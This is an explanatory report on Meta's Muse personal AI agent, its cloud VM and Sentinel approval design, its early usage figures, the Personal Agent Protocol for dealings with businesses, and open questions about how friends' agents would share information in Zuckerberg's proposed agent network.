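# Zuckerberg's plan for a large online network of Muse AI agents

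## What Muse is and how it works

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It carries out everyday tasks such as writing and sending email, booking a trip or buying groceries. Each user has a separate copy, called "a Muse." Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company wants to connect billions of Muses in a single network, where they would work together for people and businesses. The network was still a goal at that point, but millions of people were already using Muse.

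### One task from request to result

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, whereas a chatbot replies with text and leaves the person to act on it. Both use the same kind of language model, but an agent also has software that gives the model tools, such as a browser, access to the person's email and a way to pay. The model reads the current state of the task and picks the next step, such as opening a web page. The software carries out that step and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or a person has to make a decision.

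The dinner party example in Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), shows the difference well. Suppose the host writes that six friends are coming on Saturday. A chatbot would reply with a menu and perhaps a shopping list. The host would then copy the list into a grocer's website, write the invitations, and try to recall which guest can't eat nuts.

With Muse, the host sends the same message in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Muse can turn a recipe video the host saved on Instagram into a grocery list and suggest a menu to go with it. Its memory holds the friends' dietary restrictions, which may have come up only once, weeks earlier, in a conversation about something else. Muse checks the plan against these restrictions before the invitations go out. It also requests the host's approval before sending the invitations, because sending a message in someone's name counts as a sensitive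 action.

Meta's example ends with the invitations, but its description of how Muse pays shows how the shopping would work. Muse opens the grocer's site in its own browser, fills the basket and asks for approval again. It then pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number to hide the host's real card details. Muse keeps working if the host closes the app, and sends a message when it needs a decision or when something changes, such as a guest dropping out. Afterwards the host can read a log of everything Muse did and what it still plans to do.

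The grocer may have only a website made for human shoppers, which Muse has to click through much as a person would. Or it may run a business agent, an AI system that answers and acts for a company when customers or their agents contact it. Muse and the business agent then settle the order between them. Much of what Meta would have to work out for its network is how agents should do this and on whose terms.

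All this takes far more computing than a chat reply. Developers measure and charge for a model's work in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. A menu suggestion might take a few hundred tokens. An agent that reads a dozen web pages, plans, and starts again when a form fails will use many times that number. *Muse’s mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying at Meta Connect, the company's conference, that Muse would be free for "a huge number of tokens". Meta expects to recover the cost through small transaction fees, and it sells subscriptions to heavier users.

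### A cloud computer for each user

Muse runs on what Meta calls Muse Secure VM, not on the user's phone. Meta gives every user a virtual machine (VM), a computer that exists in software and shares physical hardware with many others but keeps its own files and programs. Reece describes it as an 8 GB server and quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who stressed that it is persistent, meaning that files and unfinished work remain between sessions. That is why Muse can continue a task after the phone goes dark. The browser also runs there, and the user can watch it work, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

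The other purpose of the separate machine is containment. It holds the agent together with the user's data and login credentials, and Meta built it so that no other person's agent can get in. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that the agents cannot reach each other. The network Zuckerberg described six weeks later would therefore need some controlled way for Muses to connect, and the launch announcement doesn't describe one.

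Reece, a software developer who was mostly impressed with Muse, doubts that much of the underlying technology is new. Reece says that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also comes with an 8 GB server, and that hardly anyone knows this. Muse was modeled on OpenClaw, an agent that enthusiasts had been running on their own computers for some months. Nat Friedman, who works on AI at Meta, wrote that his team built Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw "heavily inspired" it as a product. Friedman had bought hundreds of Mac minis for Meta's AI staff after trying OpenClaw in January. Muse also uses the same kind of file, named SOUL.md, to describe the agent's character in plain text.

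On this account, Meta mostly contributed the packaging. OpenClaw suits people who are happy to set up a server, whereas a Muse user installs an app and starts typing. A plan for billions of agents depends on this easy setup, since few people will ever configure an agent by hand. Meta can also reach those people unusually easily through its existing apps, which had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga's (2026) Associated Press report, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

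The Muse agent launched on a model called Muse Spark, which Meta had updated to version 1.3 six days before. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that the update would help with personal agents. On 12 October, Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, designed to carry context between conversations and to keep trying when a first approach fails. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta promised the model to Muse users "soon", with subscribers first. In late November, Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (2026) still described Muse as running on Muse Spark.

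### Access, suggestions and approvals

A new Muse can do little until its user gives it access to accounts and services. The user names it, and it connects to their Facebook and Instagram profiles for context, according to Social Media Today. The user chooses which other services to connect and how much access to allow. With email, for example, the user decides whether Muse can only read messages or also send them, and can withdraw either permission later. Muse can log in with stored passwords and use stored payment details, but Meta says the agent never sees them.

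Muse saves what it learns along the way in its memory, which the user can edit by telling it to forget something. It also uses this memory to message the user first, which ordinary chatbots mostly don't do. In one of Meta's promotional images, Muse points out that Halloween is near and offers to order costumes. In Meta's other examples, it adjusts a training plan as other parts of someone's life change, or tries to lower a bill. The quality of these suggestions depends on what Muse can access. If it can't read the user's calendar or inbox, it has little information beyond what the user types and what is in their Meta profiles.

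Muse can reach the internet only through a second agent, which Meta named Sentinel. Both run on the same virtual machine, but the operating system keeps them apart. According to Constantin, Sentinel treats reading from a service differently from writing to it, and its permissions expire after a time. It lets low-risk actions through automatically and holds consequential ones until the user approves them. So in the dinner-party case, Muse could compare salmon prices at several shops without asking, but the user would have to approve both the invitations and the payment.

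Deciding when Muse should ask for approval is a design problem. If it asked about every page it opened, the host could do the shopping faster alone, but if it never asked, a misread request could end in a paid order. The problem gets harder as more people are involved, because a message from one person's Muse to another's is also a form of writing, and two agents might exchange a dozen messages to set a dinner date. Meta's launch material covers approvals for a single person dealing with websites and apps, but not how often people would have to step in once agents talk mainly to other agents.

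These descriptions come from Meta, which had not finished building the system. The company announced plans to release Muse Confidential VM later in 2026. This version would be encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta could not look inside.

### How many people use it

Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to Veiga. Veiga's story wrongly gives August as the month of the launch; Meta dates its own announcement 8 September. Canadians could not find Muse in their App Store on the first day, as Quintet (2026) reported in *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent*. It became available there on 18 September, according to Blake (2026) in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*. Ten million accounts in about six weeks, or roughly one adult in thirty, is fast growth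 for a product open only to adults in two countries.

An account, though, shows only that someone signed up, not that they connected an inbox, gave Muse a task, saw it through to the end or ever came back. Signing up is free and easy, and Muse got a lot of publicity that autumn. As reported on 21 October, about a quarter of account holders, or some 2.5 million people, were using Muse daily.

Internal Meta data offer a partial check. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The difference presumably consists of people who opened the app or read a suggestion but typed nothing. If "daily use" on 21 October included such visits, fewer than 2.5 million people gave Muse a job that day. Still, the figures are consistent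 with each other, and they suggest that the number of regular users is well below the headline number.

None of these counts measures finished tasks. For a network, the most useful count would be narrower still, covering only Muses with enough access and standing permission to make agreements with others on their owners' behalf. A Muse that someone named in September and then abandoned could not book a restaurant table for its owner, but it still counts toward the 10 million.

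Growth in North America seems to have slowed after the first rush. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 9 November that Muse had passed 11 million users. Up to 21 October, Muse had gained an average of at least 230,000 accounts a day. Even if the total was just under 12 million on 9 November, Muse had gained at most about 105,000 a day since then, less than half the earlier rate. This comparison assumes that Ingham's figure was up to date and that its "users" are the same as Zuckerberg's accounts. Slower growth in the second month would also be expected after a heavily publicised launch, so it is weak evidence of where the total will settle.

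Since then Meta has looked for new users abroad. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Muse opened in the United Kingdom on 24 November, on phones, on the web and in WhatsApp, with support for local shops and travel services. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet were among the companies connected on the first day, according to Faisal. Muse opened in the European Union on 7 December, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) offers European readers a ski weekend in the French Alps as a sample booking. The 11 million figure predates both launches and covers only North America. Growing from 11 million to even one billion Muses would take about a ninetyfold increase.

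## What Zuckerberg said and the case he made

### The statement of 21 October

Zuckerberg described the network on Meta's third-quarter earnings call, after reviewing Muse's first six weeks. He said Meta expected Muse to serve billions of people, and that this was "both our mission and our strategy." The mission was to give each person a capable agent, and the strategy was the network, because "billions of Muses in a network at scale" would "get more done for people and businesses by working together." Meta therefore wanted a "large-scale Muse network as quickly as possible." *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the whole passage.

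He said little more about it. In 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call, the network takes up two sentences of a long opening statement that also covers Meta's apps, AI models and smart glasses. He mentioned it three more times, saying that cash from Meta's existing business could pay for expanding it, that Muse Wonder and later models would power it, and that its growth was hard to predict. In these later mentions, "the Muse network" could just mean Muse and all its users. The translation is abridged and AI-assisted, so it shows the order of his points more reliably than his exact words.

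Zuckerberg also made the case in a Facebook post after the results came out. Judging by the extracts in Europa Press' *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026), the post contains the same claim about billions of Muses and the same plan for free use, paid subscriptions and fees from merchants. So the network was part of a prepared text, but it is missing from the short written statement that Veiga quotes, in which Zuckerberg wrote of "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone."

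Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than people. Zuckerberg's "personal" version is a superintelligent agent that works toward one person's goals, and he presents Muse as an early form of it. On the call he said that Muse had proved there was demand for such a product, and that the next phase would focus on adding users, increasing revenue and lowering computing costs.

### The argument in five steps

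Zuckerberg didn't number his points, but together they form an argument:

1. Everyone should have a capable personal agent, and providing one is Meta's mission.
2. Agents get more done when they work together.
3. A network of agents becomes more useful as it grows, so Meta should build a large one quickly.
4. Charging everyone at the start would slow this growth, so most people should get Muse for free.
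5. Revenue will follow once many people use Muse, largely from fees on purchases.

Zuckerberg bases the mission on a view of society he set out in a 6,500-word essay in August 2026. He holds that a society prospers when ordinary people have powerful tools, and that AI is safest when many people have it and can keep each other in check. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports his example from cybersecurity. If one AI can break into systems, he argues, everyone should get an AI that can harden their own. Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided the essay as fantastical. On the call, Zuckerberg repeated the principles about prosperity and safety without offering evidence for them.

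Someone could accept all of this and still see no reason to connect the agents. The principles support many people having agents, which any mix of companies could supply. Zuckerberg also warned in the essay about a few companies controlling advanced AI, and one company running billions of agents seems to be an example of that. The encrypted virtual machines that Meta has promised would partly address this concern, since Meta couldn't read the information a Muse has. But Meta would presumably still decide how the network works and who can join.

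Zuckerberg's case depends mostly on the claim that agents get more done together, which he asserted without giving evidence. He introduced it with "we think" and immediately concluded that Meta should build the network quickly. Muse's usage figures couldn't have supported the claim either, because Meta had sealed each Muse in its own virtual machine. The six weeks of use covered only agents working separately, each for one person.

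The claim would hold for some jobs. The host of the dinner party could have Muse ask the six guests' Muses which evenings are free and who can't eat nuts, instead of waiting for six people to reply. But Muse wouldn't turn a recipe video into a shopping list any faster if other people had agents too. How much a network adds therefore depends on how many of the things people want from Muse involve somebody else's agent. Zuckerberg says the most common use so far is shopping, followed by productivity tools and connections to services such as email and calendars. For shopping, Muse has to connect to a shop, and connecting to the Muses of a billion other shoppers would add little.

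If cooperation does help, it requires scale, which would give Meta a reason to hurry. If a share *p* of adults have an active Muse and the six guests are a random sample of adults, the chance that all six have one is *p*⁶. If every account in October was active, about one adult in thirty in the United States and Canada had a Muse, which makes the chance roughly one in 700 million. It is still under 2% when half of all adults have one, and 53% when nine in ten do. Friends tend to take up the same apps, so the real odds would be much better at every stage, and the host's Muse could always send the remaining guests an ordinary message. Still, arrangements within a group work smoothly only when nearly everyone in the group has joined.

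By the same arithmetic, how many of the people someone deals with have a Muse seems a better measure than "billions" worldwide. A host in Toronto gains nothing from a hundred million Muses in India unless one of them belongs to a guest. Muses could be common in one city or circle of friends long before the worldwide total is impressive. Buying from a shop requires only two agents, the customer's and the shop's, so this part of a network could become useful much sooner.

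Yildirim reports that Meta isn't "charging everyone up front" partly because it wants more people to join. As with social networks, a price that keeps some people out also makes the service worse for those who pay. Zuckerberg offered no direct test of this reasoning, such as sign-ups at different prices, though ten million accounts in six weeks at least show that a free Muse can spread fast. He had given a different reason a month earlier at Meta Connect, where Reece quotes him as saying "We believe that Muse will make you money." He presented free use as Meta's way of standing behind that belief. Meta had therefore decided to keep Muse mostly free before the October call, when Zuckerberg added the network as a second reason.

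His best evidence supported his claim that revenue will follow use. More than a quarter of Muse's users shop with it, and they spend over $200 per purchase on average. Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because people were buying more than either company had expected, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Plaid, a company that links apps to people's bank accounts, told Meta that it had never seen so much traffic from connections in any other service. This shows that people will let an agent spend real money, which was far from obvious a year earlier, but not what share of a sale businesses will pay Meta. Zuckerberg still expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

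Some of the other figures from the call are easy to misread. Zuckerberg said that Muse was at "more than twice the level that Threads started at." In 东方财富网's translation, he is comparing retention, meaning how many users keep coming back. Osmonbekov places the remark right after the ten million accounts, which makes it sound like a count of users, but Threads, Meta's text-posting app, reached 100 million users in five days, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). The quarter of users who are active "daily" are the share who use Muse on any given day, and they need not be the same people each time.

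He added that early users become more likely to stay the longer they have had Muse. That is true of most products, because people who dislike a product leave early. Such retention would support the case for personal agents, but it has no bearing on whether the agents should be connected.

### How the idea developed

Zuckerberg's aim of giving everyone a personal AI is older than Muse. In July 2025, hours before an earnings call, he published a letter about AI that "helps you achieve your goals," which he expected people to use especially through smart glasses (Field, *Mark Zuckerberg promises you can trust him with superintelligent AI*). That October he told analysts that he wanted Meta to become the leading AI lab and to build "personal superintelligence for everyone," according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. By July 2026 the aim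 had become more concrete. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* (2026) describes it as an always-on agent for billions of people, despite the high cost of computing.

The Muse product came after the letter. Zuckerberg said on the October call that it took about eight months to get from an idea on a whiteboard to a finished product, which puts the start around January 2026, when Friedman was trying out OpenClaw. *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a report by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, covers a 25 September interview in which Zuckerberg recalled building an early version at home with Friedman and Wang from open-source tools. They concluded that billions of people would want such an agent if they didn't have to buy a Mac mini and type commands into a terminal. "Billions" was thus a guess at how many people would want their own agent, well before Zuckerberg used the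 number to argue for a network.

Around the September launch, Zuckerberg spoke only about what Muse would do for individual users. In Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, an interview released on launch day, he said he wanted to give everyone in the world an agent that would "work on their behalf 24/7." At Connect two weeks later, he called Muse the "centerpiece of our vision" and predicted that billions of people would use it to "accomplish their goals and improve their lives."

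Wang's post about why he is building Muse has the same focus. It opens with "Most people never say what they want" and then lists wishes such as eating better, opening a bakery or spending more time with family. Reece, who archived the post, found it "almost shockingly personal" compared with Meta's usual talk of connecting people, which he translates as "scale to everyone and serve ads." Less than four weeks after Reece wrote this, Zuckerberg was again talking about connection and scale, this time for agents.

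In the 25 September interview, Zuckerberg made one remark that comes close to describing the network. He imagined people and several agents taking part in the same group chat or meeting in 2030, with the agents perhaps appearing as holograms. People would be present and could follow what the agents were doing, whereas in the network he described in October, Muses might settle most things among themselves.

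On 12 October Zuckerberg and Wang appeared on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison. Collison co-founded Stripe, which handles Muse's payments. When asked for their favorite uses of Muse, both described one agent working for one person. Wang's Muse, named Oiler, buys him obscure teas every week from farms in places such as Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg's Muse watches him through cameras in his gym and coaches him in mixed martial arts. It has to process the video and give advice within the one-minute break between rounds, and Zuckerberg keeps telling it to work faster.

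The conversation also included about twelve minutes on agentic commerce, meaning buying and selling by AI agents. That topic could easily include agents dealing with each other, so he may have aired part of the idea nine days before the call. Another part of the episode is titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all." If a Muse network worked as Zuckerberg hopes, it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because people would have good reason to choose the agent that most others already use.

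On 21 October, Zuckerberg first linked cooperation between Muses to growth. Until then, he had wanted billions of Muses because billions of people might each want one. Now each Muse was also supposed to benefit from the others, so the number of users became part of what Meta was offering, and how soon Meta reached that number mattered.

### What he left open

Zuckerberg didn't explain what "working together" would involve, as Yildirim pointed out on the same day. The phrase could describe several different systems. In a modest one, the Muses of people who know each other would exchange messages to set a date or split a bill, which requires little more than a list of approved contacts. A small firm's Muse might also take orders from its customers' Muses. A far more ambitious network would pool what the agents learn, so that if a plumber overcharged one household, the other Muses on the street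 would have that information. This would require information to leave the virtual machines that Meta built to keep it in.

Even a simple exchange of messages raises the question of what one Muse may tell another. Zuckerberg came closest to an answer in the September interview, using the example of a restaurant booking. An agent may know that its user has an allergy or is pregnant, and he said it should complete the booking while disclosing as little as possible. He described this as ordinary social sense, which Meta tries to train into its models. The dinner party shows why this is hard to turn into a rule. A guest's Muse should tell the host's Muse about a nut allergy but not about a pregnancy, yet the pregnancy also affects what the guest can eat. People handle this with a vague excuse for avoiding soft cheese. Zuckerberg hasn't said whether a Muse may do the same, or whether it must ask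 its owner first.

It is also unclear who could join. Zuckerberg spoke only of Muses, so people who use another company's agent might be left out. The Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard that Meta is developing with partners including Shopify and Walmart, will let any personal agent deal with participating companies, but it does not cover dealings between two people's agents. Meta's long-term goal for businesses is a network of Muses that serves small and medium-sized firms first, followed by a version that larger companies can build into their own systems, according to 财联社's *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026). Zuckerberg did not say whether owners would have to opt in, or whether a Muse could commit its owner to anything without asking.

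He also gave no date beyond "as quickly as possible." The closest he came to a schedule was saying that Meta is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. That might fall short of the "billions" in his argument. The figure also counts only people, and agents that negotiate with each other would probably use more computing per person than agents that work alone. He said Muse was already "very compute intensive to run."

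Analysts don't seem to have pressed him on how the network would work. 东方财富网's summary includes no question about Muses talking to other Muses. The questions in it were mostly about the cost and shortage of computing power, how Muse would become profitable, friction between shopping agents and merchants, and the losses at Reality Labs, Meta's division for smart glasses and virtual reality. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, conceded that business adoption "will likely be uneven" but expected more businesses to join once agents had shown they could operate safely.

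Meta doesn't appear to have filled these gaps since the call. Its main Muse announcements since then were the launches in the United Kingdom and the European Union. The launches brought in users and partner companies, which a network would need, but Meta did not use them to explain how one person's Muse would find another's or what the two agents could agree on.

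## How Muses would deal with businesses and with each other

A Muse network would need to connect Muses with businesses and different people's Muses with each other. Meta has got much further with businesses. It has helped write a public standard for how agents deal with companies, and since November Muse has looked for that standard on every site it visits. Meta has published no design for how different people's Muses would deal with each other. The only evidence on this is some code that mentions an unreleased feature, and a rival company's account of its own agent.

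### The Personal Agent Protocol

Meta, which makes agents for customers, leads the work on the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed "Poppy," with Sierra, which makes customer service agents for businesses. *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's profile of its co-founder, lists him as a former chief technology officer of Facebook and a current board member of OpenAI. It also dates Sierra and Meta's announcement of the protocol to 6 October 2026, draft 0.1 to 9 October and version 1.0 to 13 November. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in a month, which is quick for a standard that its authors want banks and airlines to build on.

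The Personal Agent Protocol's website calls the situation without the protocol "all or nothing." A company can block agents, or an agent can sign in as its user and do anything the user can. Companies then try to detect agents, and the agents' makers try to avoid detection. Poppy adds levels in between. In the website's example of a hotel, any agent may search for rooms, and an agent whose user has signed in may also see that user's reservations and book a room if the user approves.

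To deal with a participating company, an agent first fetches a small file, poppy.json, from a fixed place on the company's web domain. The file contains the company's name, the address of its sign-in server, the permissions an agent can request and the ways of doing business with the company. The agent then checks that the sign-in server lists the company's domain as one it serves. Without this check, a fraudulent shop could name a respectable company's sign-in server in its own file, and agents might give the shop access to that company's customers.

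The agent starts its visit as a guest, with no user signed in. Guests can check stock or ask about returns, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent guide to the standard. Many errands require only guest access.

If the task involves the user's account, the user signs in through OAuth, a common way to give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. Apps often use it when they ask for permission to read someone's calendar. The user signs in on the company's own page and chooses what to allow, and the company then issues the agent a digital pass. This access lasts until the user or the company withdraws it. Poppy also allows a company to let the agent sign in with the user's email address and password.

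*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes how the software company Datalayer built these steps from draft 0.1. Datalayer's agent has to prove with every request that the pass belongs to it, so a thief who copied only the pass couldn't use it. The agent also gives each company a different ID for the same user, so two shops can't match their customers by ID, though they could still match them by name or email address.

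Draft 0.1 gave users only two options, read-only access or permission to make changes. Someone who wanted Muse to move a hotel booking would have had to grant a permission that might also have let it cancel the booking or change a saved address. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (박, 2026) explains that version 1.0 lets each company define its own permissions. The specification's sample company has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and handling saved addresses. Each comes with a plain description for the user, and the company can flag changes that can't be undone. Most people will probably accept whatever settings a company recommends, so those defaults are important.

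The company also chooses how the agent gets the work done, and it can offer up to three routes:

- **Its website.** The agent browses the ordinary pages, but its browser identifies the session it belongs to, so the company can apply the user's permissions on each page.
- **A programming interface, or API.** The agent sends a structured request, such as two dates and a number of guests, and gets structured data back without having to read a page.
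- **Its business agent.** The two agents exchange messages, which suits requests that don't fit a form. Each side has to state whether a person or an AI is speaking, and the user can join in directly.

One session covers all three routes, so a question the agent asks as a guest and a change it makes after signing in belong to the same visit, and nobody has to start again on each channel. In an example on the protocol's website, a fictional agent, Atlas, returns a jacket by talking to the shop's business agent. In another, a customer with a faulty internet connection ends up talking to a human employee. In a third, Atlas uses all three routes to deal with a delayed flight.

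### What the protocol leaves out

Draft 0.1 postponed payments, push notifications and finer permissions. Version 1.0 added the permissions and a way to write extensions for particular industries, and Shopify helped write the first one for commerce. Push notifications, signed approvals and payments tied to a specific approval are on the roadmap. A shop can therefore use Poppy to let Muse fill a basket today, but the core protocol has no standard way to prove that the user agreed to the price.

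Companies' software has also lagged behind the specification. 박 looked at the files of three Shopify shops and the online bank Mercury on 17 November, four days after the release, and found that all four still used version 0.4. Versions 0.4 and 1.0 are incompatible, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used any of the four. Muse presumably reads both versions, since Sierra says the protocol is switched on for every Muse user and every Shopify merchant.

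*個人代理協議Poppy 1.0登場 Shopify與銀行巨頭搶先支援AI串接* (葉, 2026) names three other standards that Poppy builds on. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, gives AI programs access to outside tools and data. OpenAPI is a common format for describing programming interfaces, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, from Google and several retailers, covers the steps of a purchase. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (poppy.md, 2026) uses the example of an agent arriving at a store to show what each standard does. A standard from Visa and Cloudflare can prove which agent it is. Poppy establishes which customer sent it and what it may change, and other standards then carry the requests and handle the cart and payment. poppy.md acknowledges that the real boundaries are less clear and expects some of these standards to merge or disappear.

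### A hotel booking under the protocol

Suppose a woman in Chicago asks Muse for a room in Lisbon from Friday to Sunday, and the hotel supports everything in version 1.0. Muse fetches the hotel's file and, still as a guest, sends the dates to the hotel's programming interface. The interface returns a list of rooms with prices and cancellation terms, and Muse shows her the two that fit her budget.

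She picks one and signs in on the hotel's page so that the booking goes in her loyalty account. She lets Muse see and change her bookings but not access her saved addresses. Muse shows her the hotel, the nights and the total of €310, and books once she approves. Muse would presumably pay through Link, as it does elsewhere, because Poppy doesn't yet tie payments to approvals.

Two weeks later the airline moves her flight to Saturday, and she tells Muse to shift the stay by a day. Muse still has access, so she doesn't need to sign in again. It reads the booking and finds that the programming interface can't change a discounted rate, so it starts a conversation with the hotel's business agent, which can see the same booking and permissions. The business agent offers Saturday to Monday for €40 more.

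In Datalayer's software, a business submits its offer as a numbered version, and the agent confirms it only after the user approves that exact version. If the hotel raised the extra charge to €55 in the meantime, that would create a new version, which her approval of €40 would not cover. Until the protocol supports signed approvals, the hotel would still have to rely on its own records and Meta's in a dispute over what she agreed to.

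Because Poppy lacks push notifications, the hotel would have no standard way to alert her Muse if a burst pipe closed her room. The hotel would email her, and Muse would find out if it could read her inbox or happened to check the booking.

Few companies offer the whole sequence yet. Turkish Airlines comes fairly close, according to 박. An agent there can look up fares and find a booking from its reference number and the passenger's surname. It can also search for an upgrade to business class, which the passenger approves before paying. The airline is still working on a way for passengers to complete the purchase without leaving the conversation.

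### The same booking by clicking

If the hotel has no Poppy file, Muse can do the job in its own browser, as it did at launch. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths. Muse opens the hotel's site, dismisses the cookie notice, uses the date picker and reads the results off the page. It logs in with the woman's stored password. To change the booking later, it has to find the right menu, and the site may then require guests with discounted rates to phone.

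Once Muse has logged in this way, it can do anything her account allows, including spending her loyalty points or closing the account. Muse's own approval system, Sentinel, should still stop it from doing such things without asking, but Meta's software is then the only thing enforcing her limits. Under Poppy, the hotel enforces them too, so if Muse misread its instructions and tried to change her address, the hotel's server would refuse.

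Clicking through web pages also costs Meta more than using a programming interface. A booking that took 15 pages of 5,000 tokens each would require Muse to read 75,000 tokens, while six exchanges of 500 tokens with a programming interface would total 3,000. These numbers are made up and real sites vary widely, but a gap like this matters to a company that plans to give most people their tokens for free.

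Li, Meta's finance chief, expects the market to move away from agents that click through websites as a person would. Neely (2026), an adviser on business and AI, agrees in the commentary *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a direct connection works better than filling in web forms. Cost, reliability and control all favor Li's forecast, and Muse already tries Poppy first.

Still, clicking requires no work from the hotel, an advantage no protocol can match. A family guesthouse with a ten-year-old website may never publish a Poppy file, but its guests will still want to book. Poppy also keeps web pages as one of its routes, so some agents will keep clicking with the company's consent. The practice most likely to fade is agents passing for their users, and how quickly it fades depends on how many companies join.

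### Why friends need something different

Poppy solves a fairly simple problem. A hotel wants strangers' agents to find it, and they can look for it at its web domain. The customer can sign in to an existing account there. The hotel can also offer every customer the same list of permissions and use fixed policies for most answers.

None of this applies to two friends. Most people have no web domain, and wouldn't want every agent to be able to contact theirs. Ben doesn't have an account with Ana, so his Muse has nothing to sign in to. What his Muse should tell hers also depends on their relationship, since people tell a sister things they wouldn't tell a colleague. And each side has a person who may want to make the final decision.

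Existing standards offer parts of a solution. Agent2Agent, which Google started and the Linux Foundation now runs, defines how two agents exchange messages. It would let Ana's Muse talk to Ben's, but it wouldn't establish whether Ben had agreed to the conversation. PACT, a consent protocol from Instinct and the business-agent company Decagon, covers an agent's identity and its authority to act for a customer. It launched on the same day as Poppy and, according to poppy.md, now feeds into Poppy's working group. Both PACT and Poppy deal with consent between customers and companies, and Meta hasn't indicated whether it would adapt either for friends.

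### Trusted Network

The best clue to Meta's plans comes from the news site RuntimeWire, which read 69 files of Muse's code. It found references to a feature named Trusted Network, which appears to let people connect with contacts they choose. The code also refers to invitations, connection reviews and safety codes, but RuntimeWire found no proof that the feature works.

These pieces would make sense for connecting friends' Muses. An invitation lets one Muse reach another without a public directory. A connection review might be a screen where Ben checks who is asking before he accepts, or one where he later looks over what his contacts' Muses may do. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp already have something like safety codes, which two people can compare on their phones to make sure nobody is intercepting their chat. A similar check between agents could stop a stranger from setting up a Muse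 under Ana's name and asking Ben's Muse where he will be on Thursday.

All of this is inferred from names in code, and other readings are possible. Facebook once had a feature called Trusted Contacts that let friends help someone back into a locked account, and Trusted Network could be similarly limited. Software companies also write code for many features they never release, and Meta doesn't appear to have announced or released this one.

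If the feature does connect Muses, it suggests a modest design in which people would add contacts one at a time, forming many small circles of friends, family and colleagues. That would still allow "billions of Muses in a network," but each could reach only a few dozen others. The virtual machines would also stay mostly isolated from one another, with a limited connection for each contact that a person had approved.

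### Instinct

Another company may already have this working. The start-up Instinct says that its users' personal agents, also called Instinct, already arrange meetings and dinners with one another. *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק* (וייזברג, 2026), an Israeli profile, calls the company an intriguing competitor to Meta. Its founder started it at 23 after dropping out of university, and within about a year it had raised $1.35 billion and was valued at about $10 billion. Instinct is also helping to develop Poppy.

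People use Instinct through iMessage, WhatsApp and email. *Instinct invite* (Neely, 2026) is an enthusiastic user's account from September. Neely's Instinct sends a news summary every morning, manages an inbox, makes bookings and warns of commute problems. Neely didn't have to set up access to email or text messages through other companies' software, and found some of Instinct's unprompted suggestions startlingly good.

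The post doesn't mention Instinct dealing with anyone else's agent. That is weak evidence against the maker's claim, because the user may not have needed the feature or may not have known anyone else who had it. But it means the company's own statement is still the only support for the claim. It would help to know how many dinners the agents have arranged and how often a person had to step in.

Two features of Instinct would make such arrangements easier. It was still invite-only in September, so people tended to get it from friends who already had it. It also works through ordinary messages, so it can write to someone who has no agent and wait for a reply. Muse could do the same through WhatsApp.

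### Arranging a dinner

Suppose Meta has released something like Trusted Network, and Ana wants to have dinner with Ben and Carla. Each of them has a Muse, and all three have accepted each other's invitations. Ana's Muse coordinates the dinner, so the guests' Muses exchange messages with hers and not with each other. Each step requires giving another Muse some information, and there is usually a related fact that it doesn't need.

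| Step | What has to be shared | What can be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Who is inviting, and that it's for dinner | Whom Ana thought of inviting first |
| Finding an evening | A few evenings that suit Ben | What he is doing on the others |
| Moving something | That Carla could free up Wednesday if necessary | That on Wednesdays she sees a therapist |
| Choosing an area | A part of town, or a maximum journey time | Ben's home address and where he is now |
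| Setting a price | A rough limit | That Ben has just lost his job |
| Choosing the food | No shellfish | Whether the reason is medical or religious |
| Confirming | Yes or no | Why somebody dropped out |

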